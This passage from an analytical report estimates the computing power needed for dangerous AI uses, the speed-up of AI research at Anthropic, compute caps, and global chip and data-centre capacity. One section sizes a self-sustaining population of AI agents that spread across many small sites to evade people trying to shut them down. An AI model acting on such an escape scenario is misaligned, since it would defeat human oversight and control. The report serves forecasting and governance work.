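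Extra compute at run time helps most in areas such as code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can test whether something worked. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget. This matters for biological weapons because an agent can't find out whether an organism will grow by thinking longer, and would have to wait for a laboratory result.

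A weak model may also keep repeating the same mistakes. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or tokens, but nobody knows how much more it would have needed. For ordinary customers, running a model for longer stops being worthwhile when hiring a person becomes cheaper. That limit is less useful for predicting misuse, because an attacker may need a specialist who would refuse the job.

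### From one task to a workforce

A dangerous system needs anywhere from a few servers to a large data centre, depending on its task. The next table uses the earlier range of 0.23 to 3.4 copies per Blackwell chip, except for the single attack, where the minimum is the hardware needed to hold the model in memory.

| Use | Copies | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a small network | 1 | About 14 |
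| A lasting population of agents | 1,000 | 290 to 4,400 |
| Replacing 5,000 researchers | About 400 | 120 to 1,800 |
| Research workforce in *AI 2027*, early 2027 | 300,000 | 88,000 to 1.3 million |

The evidence is strongest for a single harmful task, at least in cybersecurity, because AISI measured both the outcome and the cost. A novice seeking help with a biological weapon would need even less computing power, since a person reads and works in a laboratory far more slowly than a model writes. A lack of hardware is therefore unlikely to stop them. Access to a capable model without safeguards matters more, as do the physical steps of making the weapon.

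Running a thousand agents all year would cost about $96 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's hourly rate. Hosting them privately would take between 0.6 and 10 megawatts. Agents that work on separate tasks exchange little data, so their owner could spread them over many sites with 14 or more chips each, which would be much harder with a training run. But no test has shown such a population surviving. The agents would have to keep their access to hardware while people tried to find them and shut them down, and Zero Energy included no defenders.

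Replacing a research staff might take little inference compute. At the pace of the median Zero Energy run, an agent would use 30 million tokens in just over six hours, about a third of the time an expert needs for The Last Ones. Because it could also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, it would do the work of about 13 people. About 400 copies could then match 5,000 researchers for about $38 million a year, far below the cost limit in Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

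That calculation assumes that a copy can do everything a researcher does, which current models can't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For this threshold, the models' ability is a tighter constraint than the number of chips available to run them.

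The workforce in *AI 2027* is hundreds of times larger because it is meant to speed up research many times over. Even so, Dean gave it only 6% of the company's compute. He reasoned that more AI researchers would add little without enough chips for their experiments, so he gave experiments 35% by the end of 2027.

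## How much research compute does automated AI research need?

To find better training methods, researchers train a small model with a proposed change and compare the result with a baseline. They repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, because a gain in a small model may vanish in a big one. Most ideas fail, and the final training run uses only the methods that worked, so its FLOP total leaves out most of the computation used to find them.

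AI agents can propose ideas and write code much faster than people, but their experiments still need chips. A developer's pace therefore depends on its whole research budget, which covers running the agents, running their experiments, and training new models. A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research by doubling its pace of progress, which is the combined result of all that spending.

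### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on that pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

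The data covered pre-training, reinforcement learning and unreleased models, and included forecasts for a future model, according to METR's account in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Anthropic could decline its requests.

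METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because scores on such an index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, gaining points twice as fast matches Anthropic's definition of doubled progress. METR's estimates were:

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
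| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

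METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

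Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. The benchmark trend has published error ranges, but the 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

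Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's public position on how much AI speeds up its research has lagged behind its private one. In August 2026, it reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator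 in the private report.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic then said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

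The case for this is strong but incomplete. The threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and 80% is enough for that. It also requires a trend that looks likely to continue, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The evidence on speed is weaker, because the central estimate of 1.9 is just below the required factor of two and its 95% interval extends well below that. Anthropic must also compare its pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and METR warns that the earlier rate it used may have been unusually slow.

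A company can cross this threshold without AI replacing anyone. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it did so with agents that still depend on human researchers for the most important work.

### How much faster must researchers be working?

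Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's own example, in which doubled progress means 81-fold growth in effective compute in a year instead of ninefold, shows the first part of her reasoning:

- Contribution of training compute, which still only triples: 3-fold
- Contribution needed from methods, which normally triple too: 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3

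Methods must therefore fit three years of progress into one. Thomas Kwa of METR used figures of fivefold annual improvement in methods and 2.6-fold annual growth in compute in his forecast. If those were the normal rates, methods would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as usual. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

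The remaining step is to work out how much extra labour would speed up methods that much. Economists describe this kind of relationship with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. One used for AI research comes from Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. The exponents mean that doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46% (2^0.55), doubling research compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Cotra uses a simpler version in which the two inputs matter equally, so the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up in methods. If research compute stays on its old path, the two versions give:

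| Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift, equal exponents | Labour uplift, exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.4 |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one way to interpret a labour uplift of 4: AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee had no AI but could do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. This differs from hiring four times as many people, who would have to coordinate with one another.

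Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Before AI helped much, companies kept up their pace by steadily hiring more people and buying more chips. At a faster pace, the easy improvements run out sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. She says this fits informal reports of about 12 from Anthropic's staff. But EconoTimes gives 12 as the highest figure in the internal polls, and METR put little weight on the polls because employees had answered without much thought.

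METR's uncertainty about overall progress becomes much larger when converted into labour. Using the threefold figures from Anthropic's example and Greenblatt's exponents, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of a little over 2, and a speed-up of 3 requires about 19. This calculation assumes that labour accounts for the whole speed-up in methods.

### How much of the speed-up came from research compute?

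In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes that last assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Tadepalli argues that AI would give Anthropic a strong reason to do this. Once researchers can write code for ten experiments in the time one used to take, chips to run the additional experiments become more valuable.

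With Greenblatt's formula, the most profitable response is easy to calculate. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of extra compute stays constant, the company should multiply its research compute by K as well:

- Effect of labour: K^0.55
- Effect of research compute: K^0.45
- Combined speed-up in methods: K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, on a logarithmic scale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that dividing METR's 80% this way lowers AI's share of the acceleration to 44% and gives research compute 36%, with the other 20% unexplained.

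Cotra's labour uplift, the increase needed to triple the speed at which methods improve, is 7.4-fold if research compute stays on its old path but only threefold if compute rises in step. Interviews with Anthropic's staff provide some support for this. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas", and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks.

The argument is weaker if extra compute gets more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and the most valuable of those other uses are the hardest to give up. If the cost of additional compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling, research compute would grow much less than K-fold, and labour's share of the combined credit would rise from 55% to about 80%. AI's share of the total acceleration would then be about 64% (80% of 80%).

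The same would be true if Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that the formula recommends. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely after a year, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions such a company makes. A formula that gave labour much more weight would also strengthen the case for AI. Tadepalli argues against that weighting by citing Epoch AI's estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. A company would normally spend more on the input that contributes more.

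Growth in research compute can explain faster AI progress only if that growth also sped up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, from Epoch AI, puts the company's compute spending at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would support a steady pace of progress, not a doubled one. Tadepalli's explanation therefore requires either that compute grew faster in the past year than its long-run average, or that Anthropic moved chips towards research. Tadepalli infers such a change from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of its chip use.

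### Can more labour make up for limited compute?

The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are less important for long-term forecasts than its assumption that labour can always substitute for compute to some extent. A more general formula makes the degree of substitution a separate number, σ. With research compute held fixed and set to 1, it is:

speed of progress = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

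Greenblatt's version is the case where σ equals 1. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, which means that more of one is of little use without the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The consequences are very different once AI supplies a lot of labour:

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times as fast | 3.5 | 4.8 |
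| 100 times | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | No limit | No limit |

The figures for tenfold labour are too close for recent progress to show clearly which column is right. If the left-hand column is right, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, meaning a self-reinforcing acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, even with unlimited labour. If either of the other two is right, an explosion would be possible, but it would also depend on how quickly new ideas got harder to find.

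Direct estimates of σ have not settled whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their main formula suggested that labour and compute were substitutes, but a second, which accounted for the compute needed to run an experiment at the scale of the latest models, suggested that they were complements. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test ideas near full size, each test needs more compute as models grow, and a larger workforce mostly waits for results.

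AI might also loosen the limit by choosing better experiments. Learning twice as much from each FLOP would be like doubling research compute. In Greenblatt's formula, that alone would speed up progress by 37%. If labour and compute are complements, it would raise the ceiling in the table from 2.2 to about 4.4. But choosing well among small experiments is easier than deciding which ideas to test at full scale. Efficiency also can't improve forever, because some questions need a minimum amount of training to answer.

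METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Tadepalli accepts the finding but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute. If that is right, compute could become a bottleneck later, when spending can no longer grow so quickly. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion a year in two years.

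Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long argued that compute limits what research labour can achieve, expects much slower progress. He is sceptical that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, and his forecasts have put full automation decades away. METR's finding doesn't contradict this, because a company can double its pace for a year or two and still run into a limit before AI can do everything. But the finding weakens the argument that a shortage of compute is already holding back acceleration.

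### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

Most forecasters who responded to METR's assessment moved in the other direction. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

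Their revised forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is closer to replacing the whole research staff than the Automated Coder is. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

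They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
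| Trend in staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The authors call METR's assessment the biggest single reason they changed their minds, so an error in it would affect much of the forecast. The earliest date is also less reliable because it comes from the few simulations that happened to match METR's estimate, in a model that had treated this outcome as very unlikely. If those simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the expected date moves later. The authors investigated why their August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

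Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation, in which each acceleration causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that compute for experiments does not become the bottleneck and that progress on well-specified benchmark tasks carries over to research. METR considers the link between its benchmark results and wider abilities uncertain.

### How developers divide their compute

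Research takes up far more compute at a leading developer than any one training run. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that one such company's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. That share covers research, training, safety work and internal use. Combining it with You's estimate for Anthropic gives a rough idea of the budget with which the company doubled its pace, assuming that the share applies there and that a Blackwell chip costs $3 an hour:

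- Chips that $40 billion a year pays for: 40 × 10^9 ÷ (3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.5 million
- Chips not serving customers: 73% of 1.5 million ≈ 1.1 million
- Computation at 40% utilisation: 1.1 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year

This is about 27 times the outside estimate for training Mythos. Since spending quadruples each year, the average over the preceding twelve months was about half as high, at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year. The true figure could easily differ by a factor of two or three, because developers pay very different prices for chips and experiments often use chips less efficiently than long training runs do.

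This estimate is closer to an upper limit on what the threshold requires than to a minimum, because Anthropic spent the money to stay ahead of its competitors, not to find the smallest budget that would double its pace. The threshold is also relative to a developer's own earlier progress. A developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's research compute might double its pace with the same AI agents, yet still advance more slowly than Anthropic did before AI helped. The absolute size of the research budget probably matters more for the wider danger that AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to control.

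There is no standard way of reporting these budgets. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists three things it wants the public to be able to track, one of which is how compute is allocated. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log the chip-hours used by every job, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish totals checked by an independent auditor. Their illustrative company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research. Most of the rest goes to safeguards or sits idle. In Gan's starting case, 50% goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

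Sorting the jobs would be hard, because safety research can also make models more capable. Larsen and Dean would include in the total any work that advances capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise a company could relabel its capabilities experiments as safety research.

### What a cap or a delay would do

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research. Larsen and Dean have little confidence in the details. They expect a year to be too short to solve the underlying problems, so they would use it to negotiate a more lasting arrangement.

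Gan's model gives a way to check the size of this effect. In it, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, and it also rises as the AI doing the research improves. With half of all compute going to capabilities research, the journey from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. The effect of a 15% cap from the start of that period is:

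- Initial speed compared with no cap: √(0.15 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 55%
- Time needed, with total compute doubling every six months: about 25 months
- Delay: about 7 months

If research had started with 64% of the compute, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and still taken 18 months without a cap, the same calculation would give a delay of about nine months. The delay is short for such a deep cut because the company keeps adding chips, so 15% of the total soon becomes a large amount.

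The effect of a cap also depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose AI has already multiplied research labour by ten when a cap cuts research's share of compute from 64% to 15%. Research would fall to 80% of its previous speed with a σ of 2, to 52% with a σ of 1, and to 26% with a σ of 0.5. A cap therefore slows research most when experiments are the bottleneck, but that is also when an intelligence explosion is least likely to happen without a cap.

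Postponing a single training run would probably do much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Meanwhile, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research with help from its existing models. Methods keep improving, so the postponed run can use better ones than it would have in November. The AI Futures Project's response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), calls the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible.

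Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. Such a rule is likely to have more effect than postponing one run because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and they still have as many chips for experiments.

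## How much computing capacity exists, and what could it train?

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so the number running was lower, at about 16 million if installation takes three months or 12 million if it takes six.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate gives a rough total for autumn 2026:

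- Sold in the last three months of 2025: 20 million − 16 million = 4 million
- Growth from one quarter to the next: 2.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.26
- Sold from January to September 2026: 4 million × (1.26 + 1.58 + 1.99) ≈ 19 million
- Total by the end of September 2026: about 39 million

The world's total stock has grown faster over the longer period since 2022, by about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That rate would give 49 million, but it includes the 2023 sales surge, so the lower figure is more plausible. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, provide a partial check. They reached about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by You. That is 25% of the 8 million calculated above for all chips that quarter, and Google owned about the same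 share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How analysts estimate the total

Estimates of the world's total computing capacity rely mainly on sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the computing power. Analysts estimate the number of Nvidia chips by splitting the company's AI hardware revenue between chip models and dividing each share by that model's price. Epoch AI reports that this revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. At an illustrative average price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 3.4 million chips. The analysts then convert the counts to H100-equivalents.

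Most of the 90% ranges extend about 1.5-fold on either side of the central estimate. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident in its Amazon figures. The count includes chips not yet installed, leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Worn-out chips matter little while the stock grows this fast, because most of the computing power is less than two years old.

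Sales figures don't show where the chips are, so Epoch AI's analysts study individual sites using satellite images, building permits and company filings. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling units visible on a site indicate how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of how many chips the site holds. According to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

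Different kinds of evidence give similar estimates of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of computers. The company later reported that its first cluster there had about 110,000 Nvidia chips and used about 210 megawatts. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's capacity at about 850 megawatts based on its cooling, about 900 based on its power supply and at least 830 based on the company's filing.

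Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 data centres, which hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is in smaller sites and sites that analysts have not yet examined.

### The largest sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 held about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, more than any other known site. The next table compares it with other large sites, using forecasts Epoch AI made in June. The last column gives the training compute each site could deliver in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, the totals would double.

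| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1.48 million (November 2026) | 5.1 × 10^27 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.0 million (forecast for October 2026) | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.0 million (forecast for November 2026) | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 820,000 (forecast for June 2026) | 2.8 × 10^27 |
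| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 (forecast for June 2026) | 2.6 × 10^27 |

The ranking changes when the sites are compared by electrical power. In early November, New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers and Colossus 2 had about 946, but New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The figures for Abilene support OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-6 Astra. From December 2025 to March 2026, the site held about 250,000 H100-equivalents, the equivalent of 100,000 Blackwell chips. If the November forecast was right, OpenAI could now repeat that training run there with four times as many chips.

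Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of power, according to Winer's *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026), which also reports Musk's claim that this will roughly double within about 30 days. In August, Epoch AI forecast slower growth, to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. By Winer's count, Colossus 2 is already larger than all the known AI sites in the European Union combined. At 40% utilisation, it would need less than five hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which European scrutiny of a model begins.

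### Who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. But owners often rent their chips out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

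| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The other 62% includes capacity used by systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, by cloud services for other businesses, and by smaller AI developers.

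The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately calculates 1.64 million from OpenAI's spending on cloud services, close to the figure in the table. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

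These developers hold a growing share of the world's computing capacity. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of that year. With Blackwell chips, that would be roughly six to seven million H100-equivalents each, as much as all five leading developers combined used a year earlier.

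### China's position

China's largest AI sites are much smaller. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, runs one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are running there. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site to about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the estimate for Colossus 2 at the time and 5.5% of the later estimate.

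A 100-day training run at Horinger would use 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the central estimate for Claude Opus 4 and about a fifth of the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and forecasts 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. With that capacity, the site could match the estimate for Mythos in 100 days, but this would be more than a year after Anthropic finished training the model.

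China's total supply of domestic chips is also small. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910Cs by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or less than half of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. American export controls limit Huawei's access to advanced chipmaking and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Memory is the tighter limit until about 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

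Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so Huawei's output understates what they can train with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the United States allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million of them working together could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's next chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models rather than train them.

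### Why the world's chips can't all train one model

The same conversion, 100 days at 40% utilisation, gives much larger totals for groups of sites:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| All that the five leading developers used | 6.1 million | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 6.9 × 10^28 |
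| Rough total for September 2026 | 39 million | 1.3 × 10^29 |

No one could carry out the larger runs in this table today, partly because of the network that connects the chips. During training, groups of chips process different parts of the data and combine their corrections to the model's parameters before starting each new step. Chips within a group share the work of each layer of the model, so they exchange data many times per step. This requires very fast, short links, so developers keep each group inside one site. Groups can be further apart because they exchange corrections only once per step.

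Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters, each correction takes up two bytes and a step lasts ten seconds:

- Data each site sends per step: 5 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 10 terabytes, or 80 terabits
- Speed needed to finish within one step: 80 ÷ 10 = 8 terabits per second

A few optical fibres can carry that much, so a company can link a handful of its own sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Each further site adds cost and makes delays more likely, because every site must wait for the slowest one and a fault at one can hold up the rest.

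Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take many training steps alone before combining the results. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, a 2023 method of this kind, cut communication 500-fold in a test with eight groups and performed as well as ordinary training. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the model in the example.

Adding chips to a single training run also brings diminishing returns. To keep them all busy, a developer has to process more data in each step. Beyond a certain point, the extra data makes each step barely more effective, and the steps have to run in sequence. Mixing chip types adds further difficulty, because Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips run at different speeds and need different software.

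Even the figure for a single site is an upper estimate. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and Colossus 2 has several tenants. Most developers also need many of their chips to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, so using all of it for one training run would have meant shutting down ChatGPT for months. Pooling the chips of all five developers would require competitors to cooperate on one model, or a government to force them to.

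### What is being built for 2027 and 2028

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI forecast in June 2026 which sites would lead next, and in August it added a forecast for the expansion of Colossus 2:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Forecast date | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | Early 2027 | 6.3 × 10^27 |
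| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | October 2027 | 6.9 × 10^27 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | January 2028 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

If the seven-month trend continued, the largest site would have about 5.4 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so the known plans fall about a third short. But Epoch counts projects only once construction starts, and builders can finish a large site in under two years, so others may still appear.

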